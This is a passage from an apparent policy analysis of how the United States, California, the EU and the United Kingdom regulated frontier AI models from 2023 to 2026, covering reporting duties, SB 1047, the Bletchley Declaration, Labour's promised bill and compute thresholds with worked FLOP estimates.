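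*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) makes the argument in the most detail. Mehra, then a law student at Yale, accepts that Biden "plausibly derived" the reporting duty from the Act's wording, but argues that the government may collect information only to help carry out the Act, which is meant to secure the supply of goods needed for national defence. Earlier presidents used the Act for concrete needs such as wartime minerals, an oil pipeline and ventilators in the pandemic, whereas AI was not in short supply. Mehra expected judges to look for a clear connection between the order and the Act's purpose, and to be wary of finding sweeping new powers in an old law.

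The Biden administration replied that AI had become part of national defence. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, told the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte that defence now included AI, chips, satellites and drones as well as "tanks and missiles". The exchange is quoted in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA*, an account by a critic, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. Her department argued more fully in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It said that makers of military aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software were already using AI. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build advanced models, whether the models were reliable enough for equipment whose failure could kill people, and whether an enemy could disable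 or manipulate them. The government also had to prepare for adversaries using such models to develop weapons.

The administration had the stronger argument on the text. The objection about production applies mainly to Titles I and III, and the 2003 amendment expressly allows studies of industry. Mehra also takes much of the evidence for the order's purpose, such as its references to fraud and discrimination, from the opening sections, whereas section 4.2 itself refers to national defence and critical infrastructure. Mace's point about duration is harder to answer, because quarterly reports with no end date look more like supervision than a study. Whether a chatbot might help a terrorist make a pathogen is also only loosely connected to the capacity of the defence industry. No court ruled on the matter while the order was in force.

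### What the government carried out

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. It later confirmed that it had collected the information. The answers were confidential, so the public never learned which companies had replied or what their tests had found, and there is no public evidence that the reports led any company to change a model or delay a release.

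On 11 September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would make this single survey a regular requirement. According to the Federal Register (2024), a company would send a notice every quarter if it had trained a model or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an inadequate answer and seven days to clarify one. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. The rule would cover American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Unlike the AI Act, it would not cover foreign developers merely because they sold their models in the country.

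Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, roughly the working time of two and a half full-time employees. Mehra suggests that the costs could be economically significant and could delay products, but gives no figure. If Commerce's estimate was even roughly right, paperwork was a weak reason to oppose the rule.

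Security was a better objection. Mace quoted a warning by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, that the reports could become a "target list" for foreign spies, given the government's poor record of protecting its own computers. The Commerce Department acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

The comment period closed on 11 October, less than four weeks before the presidential election. Commerce did not issue a final rule before Biden left office, so the regular reporting never began.

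NIST published two guides on 26 July 2024, the order's 270-day deadline. The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* covers 12 kinds of risk and suggests about 200 actions, and the other guide covers secure software development for AI. On the same day, the new US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, released a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It advised developers to predict a model's dangerous capabilities before training it, protect the weights from theft, and release the model only once they had the risk of misuse under control. This was the closest the Biden administration came to describing a safe release, but the advice was voluntary and the document was still a draft when the order ended.

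### Why Congress passed no law

Congress could have given the reporting duty a firmer legal basis, or gone beyond it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an independent body to license them. In April 2024, another bipartisan group of senators, including Mitt Romney and Jack Reed, proposed federal oversight of frontier models to prevent biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks.

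Two other bills were more modest. One, from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, covered high-impact uses of AI and relied heavily on companies certifying their own systems. The other, from Maria Cantwell and Todd Young, would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved both in July 2024, but neither reached a vote of the full Senate.

The bills failed partly because Congress ran out of time. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums with executives, researchers and campaigners in the autumn of 2023. The roadmap that he and three colleagues published in May 2024 called for raising spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year, but it left the committees to draft safety rules. By then the election was less than six months away. Romney and Reed's group did not introduce a full bill until December. All of these bills lapsed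 when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

The more basic obstacle was disagreement about whether a new law was needed. Mace told the March hearing that Congress was taking a "first do no harm approach" because existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection already covered many uses of AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged Congress to limit the president's powers and override state AI laws. The demand to override state laws made compromise harder, since anyone who wanted stronger rules had little reason to give up those laws for a weak federal one. Connolly pointed out that even witnesses chosen by the Republicans had told an earlier hearing that the executive branch could not fully do the job without Congress.

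Mehra counts more than 120 AI bills in Congress. Only a handful became law, mostly as parts of larger packages that promoted research. In 2024, state legislators introduced 694 AI bills and enacted 80. The most ambitious state bill on frontier models came from California, where many of the leading developers have their headquarters.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, or SB 1047, in February 2024. The bill used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order but covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million. Unlike the order, it would have required developers to take precautions.

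Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol, with a redacted version for the public. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, the developer would also have needed an outside audit every year. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, and could not have punished employees who raised concerns with the authorities.

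If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model with $100 million of computing costs, a first penalty could have reached $10 million, a thousand times the maximum fine under the Defense Production Act. Under the bill, developers would have judged the risk themselves, as under the EU's Article 55, and would not have needed a licence.

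Supporters included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argued that a developer who believes a model might help to kill many people should have a legal duty to check. The leading companies had already promised to test their models, so a law would mostly require them to keep that promise and stop a less careful rival from undercutting them. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August Wiener accepted several, dropping a proposed state agency and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

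OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did many investors and eight Democratic members of Congress from California. OpenAI argued that national security risks were a matter for the federal government, but this was less persuasive because Congress was not close to passing any legislation on them. Open-source developers worried about being held responsible for what others did with weights they had published and could no longer control. The bill partly addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and transferring responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model. Even so, a company that published its weights would have had to consider what others could do after removing the safeguards, and could not have been sure how a court would judge that effort.

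The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. France, Germany and Italy had made much the same argument against the EU's rules for foundation models ten months earlier, and it is no stronger here. Newsom's point about small models is sounder, but it is a reason to add rules for small models rather than to have none for large ones. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law by Wiener that focuses on transparency.

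### The end of the order and what replaced it

Donald Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he had promised during his campaign. He used a general order that cancelled many of Biden's actions. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. On 23 January Trump told officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. NIST's voluntary guides remained available, since companies could follow them without an order. Trump could repeal the order alone, whereas the EU took eight months to postpone parts of the AI Act because the Parliament and the member states had to agree.

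The precedent set by Biden's order also survived, making it harder for a company to argue that the Defense Production Act did not apply to AI at all. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which did not want the Pentagon to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth probably meant Title I, which is far more coercive than the reporting authority that Republicans had called overreach.

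Trump issued his own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order expressly rules out using the framework to impose licensing or mandatory approval before release.

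Biden required companies to report on their own tests. Under Trump's order, the government asks for the model itself, which is more useful, but companies can refuse. The order is also narrower, because the risks of biological weapons and loss of control don't affect which models it covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

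On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department went beyond voluntary cooperation and used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the result as a "de facto" licensing system. A statutory licence would normally come with published criteria, deadlines and a route of appeal, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information, a technology news outlet.

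On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, adding to their earlier voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Outside auditors would be a real advance on the promises of July 2023, but like those promises, the accord is not backed by statute.

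## What did the United Kingdom do instead of passing a law?

British ministers asked existing regulators to apply five non-binding principles, and during 2023 they also set up a testing body and held an international summit. Britain had no general AI statute like the EU's and no reporting duty like the one Biden imposed. In February 2024 ministers accepted that the most capable models would eventually need binding rules, but the government still had not introduced a bill by December 2026.

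### The white paper of March 2023

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) came out on 29 March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4. It is a white paper, a document in which ministers set out a policy and invite comments before deciding whether to legislate. They gave regulators five principles:

- AI systems should be safe and secure, and work reliably.
- People should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and, where it matters, how the system reaches its decisions.
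- AI should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights.
- It should be clear who is responsible for a system at each stage of its life.
- People should be able to challenge a harmful decision made with AI.

Each regulator would work out what the government's AI principles meant in its own field. The government chose to regulate uses of AI because a chatbot that answers customers of an online clothes shop carries little risk, while a similar one that helps diagnose patients carries a great deal. In its example of a fictional recruitment firm that shortlists candidates with AI, the equality and data protection regulators would write joint guidance for such firms on how to detect bias and what information to provide. The government ruled out a new AI regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and conflict with the existing regulators.

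The principles had no legal force and gave the public no new rights. Some regulators had already told the government that they lacked the legal basis to apply them. Ministers expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles "when parliamentary time allows", but would not do so if the scheme worked without it. Even that duty would have bound only the regulators, who could have met it by considering a principle and deciding that their sector needed no action.

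The white paper has a short section on foundation models, its term for general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Although the EU concluded that year that these models needed specific regulation, the UK government wrote that such action "would be premature" because it might stifle innovation and slow the adoption of AI. The government also worried that it would hold the industry back if it put too much responsibility on developers, since other companies might use their models in many different ways.

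The same passage includes a suggestion that the government could monitor the computing power used to train large models, perhaps through "statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". Ministers did not pursue the idea, but Biden ordered something very similar seven months later.

### A chatbot that no regulator is responsible for

Suppose an American company puts a powerful new chatbot online in Britain, and it can guide an unskilled person through a cyberattack on a hospital. The Information Commissioner's Office can ask how the company handles personal data, and the Competition and Markets Authority can act if the company misleads its customers. The medicines regulator has a role if someone sells the chatbot as a medical device, as does the Financial Conduct Authority if a bank uses it to advise customers. The police can pursue the attacker afterwards. But none of them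 has the job of making the company check before release whether its model can help with such an attack, or fix the problem if it can.

The government acknowledged in the white paper that large language models were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator". Its answer was a central team of officials who would monitor risks across the economy and propose changes where no single regulator covered a danger. The team could have noticed the chatbot and recommended that some regulator take charge of it, but giving that regulator new powers over the developer would probably have required the legislation that ministers wanted to avoid.

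Even when a regulator is clearly in charge, the law may not hold a model's developer responsible for harm. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government's response to the consultation on its white paper, describes a made-up case in which an accountancy firm buys a hiring tool. A British company built the tool on a foundation model that a foreign developer had trained on biased employment records. A well-qualified candidate is rejected and claims discrimination. The law will usually hold the accountancy firm liable, occasionally the maker of the tool, and rarely the developer of the model, although the developer was best placed to prevent the harm.

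### From building models to testing them

The white paper mentioned a new Foundation Model Taskforce, whose original purpose was industrial. Donelan (2023), in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*, told Parliament that it would bring government and industry together to help the UK build its own capability in foundation models. By October the prime minister was presenting the £100 million invested in the taskforce as spending on AI safety, and saying it was more than any other country had spent. The number of officials working on AI in the science and technology department and its new institute grew from about 20 in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of the year.

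Rishi Sunak explained the change at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He objected to companies "marking their own homework" and argued that only a government could properly assess risks to national security. But he said the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The state would first learn to test the models itself, through a new AI Safety Institute built on the taskforce.

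That week, the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, collected experts' reactions. One expert saw a contradiction in Sunak saying that companies should not be trusted to mark their own homework while seeming content to let them carry on. In the expert's view, the proposals would identify problems over time but included no mechanism to limit the harm.

Sunak's reasoning is better than this criticism allows, because a government that cannot test a model would also struggle to enforce a rule about it. It is hard to write a good rule on how safe a model must be without knowing how to measure safety. But this does not justify postponing every law. A duty to tell the government about a model and share its test results needs much less knowledge, and would have produced some of the knowledge that Sunak said was missing. Biden signed an order with such a duty four days after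 the speech, while the UK relied on the companies' agreement to give its institute access.

### What countries agreed at Bletchley Park

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Before it began, seven AI companies published their safety policies at the government's request. Sunak had said that countries lacked a shared understanding of the risks, and he wanted the first international statement on them. On the first day, 28 countries and the EU endorsed such a statement, the Bletchley Declaration.

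The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or not. They resolved to identify and study shared risks together, and to support an international network of researchers. Each country would also develop its own policies to deal with the risks, including ways to test models and more expertise in the public sector. They agreed to meet again in 2024, and did so in Seoul that May.

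The Declaration is not a treaty, and it did not require any country to pass a law, test a model, share information about one or limit what its companies could train. It sets no deadlines apart from the next meeting and gives nobody the job of checking what the signatories do. Under the Declaration, companies building frontier models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but the countries only "encourage" them to be open about how they measure and reduce the dangers. Governments also accepted that their approaches might differ, and that they should consider the value of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" one, which is close to the title of the British white paper. The EU, which was finishing the AI Act, and the UK, which was declining to legislate, could therefore both sign without changing course.

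China's signature was the most surprising result. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China a year earlier, and Sunak expected criticism for inviting the Chinese government. He argued that a serious strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers. A government that asks its own companies to be careful will hear that Chinese competitors will not be. That argument is a little weaker once China has agreed in writing that the dangers are real. The signature also meant that later talks did not have to begin by debating whether frontier AI was a problem.

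But signing was a small concession for China, since the declaration required nothing of it. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies reached a more practical agreement that states should help test new models before and after release. China was not part of that group, so at Bletchley it agreed with the US on a description of the risks but not on what to do about them.

The summit also led to a scientific report. Sunak had proposed a panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research. The countries agreed that Yoshua Bengio would chair a review of the evidence on advanced AI.

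### The conditions for a law

On 6 February 2024, less than a year after calling action on foundation models premature, ministers published their response to the consultation, which had received 409 written submissions. For most AI, they kept their plan to regulate uses through existing bodies. They gave regulators £10 million to improve their skills and asked several of them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. The principles still had no statutory backing, and the promised duty on regulators remained under review.

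The UK government changed its position on the most capable models and made a case for "targeted binding requirements" on the few companies that build them. It wrote that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured". The requirements could cover risk management, corporate governance and transparency about training data.

Sanchez-Graells's critical commentary, *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, found very little change from the white paper. That is fair on the role of regulators, but less so on frontier models, where ministers had stopped arguing against special rules and were debating when to introduce them.

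The government would consider legislating only if several conditions were met:

- Existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and ministers had identified targeted measures that would reduce the risks.
- Ministers were not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
- Existing legal powers could not deal with the risks.
- Ministers were confident that binding measures would significantly reduce the risks without unduly holding back innovation and competition.

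The response contains evidence that some of these conditions were nearly met. Officials wrote that general-purpose systems did not fit neatly within any regulator's remit, and that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules on the developers. That comes close to saying that existing legal powers were not enough. Officials also warned that competition to release more capable systems could pull companies away from the public interest, and that voluntary arrangements would be much harder to manage if more firms joined the competition. They reported that AI developers and copyright holders, after months of government-sponsored talks, would not be able to agree on a voluntary code.

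Ministers set no date and no measurable test that would oblige them to act, such as a dangerous result in an evaluation or a company's refusal to give the institute access. The government could therefore wait for as long as it judged that its own understanding had not yet matured.

Computer Weekly reported that the technology industry welcomed the approach as a good balance between safety and innovation, and Donelan listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among its supporters. Their support is weak evidence that the policy was right, since a law would have bound these companies. The Conservative government promised an update on new responsibilities for developers by the end of 2024 but lost office in July.

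### Labour's promised bill

Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This was narrower than the EU's AI Act because it did not cover most developers or any ordinary uses of AI. It was close to what the Conservatives had said in February, but without their list of conditions.

The new government set out its plans in the King's Speech on 17 July 2024, saying it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. The accompanying list of bills for the session did not include one on AI. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that legislation would come the following year and would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding, but no such bill followed.

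Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by the autumn of 2026 the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and even on which risks they should address.

On 30 November 2026, the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about an AI bill. He indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He pointed to a cyber security bill already before Parliament, which gives the government ways to add requirements, but admitted that it did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. The government has no timetable for a dedicated AI bill.

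Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims for it: people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must report risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

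The prime minister, Andy Burnham, took the danger seriously. In a transcript published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he quotes a letter from the AI Security Institute, the renamed testing body. Its staff were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham said that some people in the AI companies had also told him that intervention was needed. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP questioning him, asked whether the companies would accept his principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work.

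Countries are due to agree the compact at a summit in November 2027, although Burnham accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. If a British bill waits for that summit, it will arrive more than three years after the King's Speech that promised it. The summit may not produce an agreement. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, hours before Burnham told the same meeting that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

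Britain's record on international texts is also mixed. In February 2025 it declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which China signed. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported in September that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control.

### The argument over waiting

Parliamentarians have pressed for a law since the first year of the policy. In August 2023, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Sunak's government to include a tightly focused AI bill in the November King's Speech. Its members feared that if Britain waited, the EU's rules would become the standard and be hard to displace. In November, Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his own bill to create an AI Authority. The House of Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed when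 Parliament closed for the election.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that studies extreme risks, was friendlier to the white paper. Its response to the 2023 consultation, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, saw "real promise" in the approach. But one of the things CLTR praised most was the recognition that foundation models might need different regulation from AI in particular sectors. It also noted that much had happened since March, including growing concern about risks to society as a whole. On this view, sector regulators may do well with hiring software and medical devices, but the government should still treat the underlying foundation models as a separate problem.

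More recent demands go beyond frontier AI. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, with stricter duties for riskier systems and stronger independent oversight. On 17 November Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained that the government's reply was overdue. It focused mostly on discrimination and privacy, which a law limited to frontier developers would barely address. The government replied to the committee on 20 November, stressing the role of existing specialist regulators, much as ministers had in 2023.

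More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). These disagreements make a bill harder to draft because each group wants it to solve a different problem, but they are less of an excuse for not producing the narrow bill in Labour's manifesto.

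Ministers made their fullest case for delay in February 2024, arguing that binding measures introduced too early, even narrow ones, could miss the real risks, quickly go out of date and stifle innovation. The EU's experience gives this argument some support, since the EU postponed its high-risk rules just before they were due to apply, and its definition of serious incidents fits AI agents badly.

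The British argument also depended on the government being able to act quickly later. In the white paper, the UK government wrote that the parliamentary system "reliably allows for" targeted measures when new problems emerge, by amending existing laws if necessary. A government with a majority can pass a short bill in weeks. But Labour won a large majority on a promise to regulate these companies, and almost two and a half years later it had not introduced a bill to do so.

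## Which models did the rules cover?

The EU and the United States each used a compute threshold to identify the most powerful models. The AI Act set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and Biden's order set one ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The UK set no threshold and did not need one while it had no legal duties that depended on one.

### Three definitions

Under the AI Act, a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high impact capabilities", according to *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site for the law. *Recital 111*, on the same site, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Crossing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities.

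Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. In the same notification, the developer may argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The developer bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the argument insufficiently supported, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk.

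The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its impact on the market. The annex presumes that this impact is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, so a model with modest capabilities could enter the top tier because many companies rely on it. After six months, the developer of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess it.

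The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a lower threshold for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. As a rule of thumb, it does if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

Biden's order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by the dangers it could pose. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), such a model also has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in a wide range of contexts and generally learns by "self-supervision", which means predicting parts of its training data without human labels. A company cannot be sure before training whether its model will fit that description, so the order used thresholds for training compute. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, and the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code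 of viruses, was 10^23.

The biological threshold, 10^23 operations, was a thousand times lower, presumably because biological models are much smaller than chatbots and a specialised one might help to design a pathogen without being able to hold a conversation. ESM3, a protein-design model from the American start-up EvolutionaryScale, would have crossed it, since the company announced in June 2024 that training had taken just over 10^24 operations. But the lower threshold fitted the order's own definition badly, because a biological model can cross it with far fewer than tens of billions of parameters and is useful in only one field. Commerce left the threshold out of the reporting rule it proposed that September, which made the rule simpler but dropped the only threshold designed for small, specialised models. Governor Newsom raised concerns about such models when he vetoed California's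 bill the same month.

The British definition of the frontier compares a model only with the most advanced models of the day, so it never needs amending. It suited an institute that could decide for itself which models to test. If a law used this definition, a company whose model was slightly behind the leader's would not know whether the law applied to it, and a rival's next release could change the answer. When ministers first considered binding requirements, in February 2024, their preliminary idea was also a numerical threshold. It would combine compute with tests of capability, and officials could change it quickly.

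Under the relative definition, a model can also stop being a frontier model without becoming any less useful to an attacker. A model with GPT-4's abilities, for example, was at the frontier in 2023 but far from it in 2026. The EU's "high impact capabilities" work the same way, but the American definition does not, because it describes fixed dangers.

### How to work out a model's training compute

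For most language models, the rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. As the model processes a token, it performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

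6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The table applies the same rule to two other models whose developers published the figures.

| Model | Parameters in use per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
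| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion total parameters, more than Meta's largest model. But it is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only a small part of the network. The formula counts only that part, which puts the model's training compute at about a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that drew worldwide attention a month later, was made by training V3 further.

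The Commission's guidelines accept this method and a second one based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Meta reported using 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision Meta used. At 40% of that speed, the total is about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 16% more than the first method gives. The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so either estimate is acceptable, but for a model near the threshold, an error of that size could determine whether the rules cover it.

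Which activities a developer has to count matters more than the choice of formula. Recital 111 includes every activity meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. A developer therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one long training run into stages.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

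### What the thresholds meant in chips and dollars

A computing cluster at the American order's limit of 10^20 operations per second would take 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at full capacity, or 29 days at a more realistic 40%. It could reach the EU's threshold in less than three days.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of training a model at each threshold in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, a blog post of March 2024. He assumed H100 chips that perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, run at 40% of their maximum speed and cost $2 an hour to rent. Each chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which gave $104 million for the American threshold and $10.4 million for the European one. At the chip speed he assumed,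 a cluster at the order's limit would contain about 50,000 H100s.

These prices cover only the final training run and depend heavily on the equipment. On Nvidia's older A100 chips, by Clark's estimate, 10^26 operations cost $119 million before the allowance for failures. Running an H100 at 16-bit instead of 8-bit precision halves its operations per second, which would double his figure for that chip, although both laws count 8-bit and 16-bit operations the same. The cost of reaching a compute threshold therefore varies with the hardware and falls as chips improve. Because California's SB 1047 included a minimum training cost, cheaper chips would not have drawn small developers into the law.

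Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected.

### How many models crossed each line

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used to train AI, had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025. Fine-tuned versions of the same model do not count separately. The table below sorts the models by the date their developers announced them.

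| Date | At or above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 21 | 0 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| End of 2026 | roughly 55 to 85 (interpolated) | about 30 (projected) |

The four models of 2023 were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Inflection-2. Inflection-2 was a borderline case, because its developer reported exactly 10^25 and the Act applies the presumption only above that number. A year later, the list included models from 11 companies, including Nvidia, the Chinese companies ByteDance and Zhipu, and the oil company Saudi Aramco, as well as the familiar laboratories. Not all of them necessarily sold their models in Europe, but Clark's prediction was holding up well. Mistral AI was the only European company on the list.

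The first model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It came out in February 2025, a month after Trump repealed Biden's order, so no company released a model that Epoch AI puts above the order's main threshold while the order was in force. The threshold could still have had an effect, because companies also had to report models that they were training or planning, and xAI must have trained much of Grok-3 before the repeal.

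The figures for the end of 2026 are much less certain. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80. For the lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Growth at a steady rate from 33 models in mid-2025 to that range implies about 55 to 85 by the end of 2026.

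Even the historical counts are uncertain, because many developers publish neither the size of a model nor the amount of data used to train it. Epoch AI therefore often infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2, for instance, was more than four times the true figure. Eleven of the 21 models counted at the end of 2024 were within a factor of 2.2 of the EU's threshold, though some of those estimates are more reliable because they rest on published details. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they were above it. The Commission can use such rough estimates to decide which companies to ask, but it needs the developer's own records to prove that a particular model crossed the threshold.

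### A fixed line in a moving field

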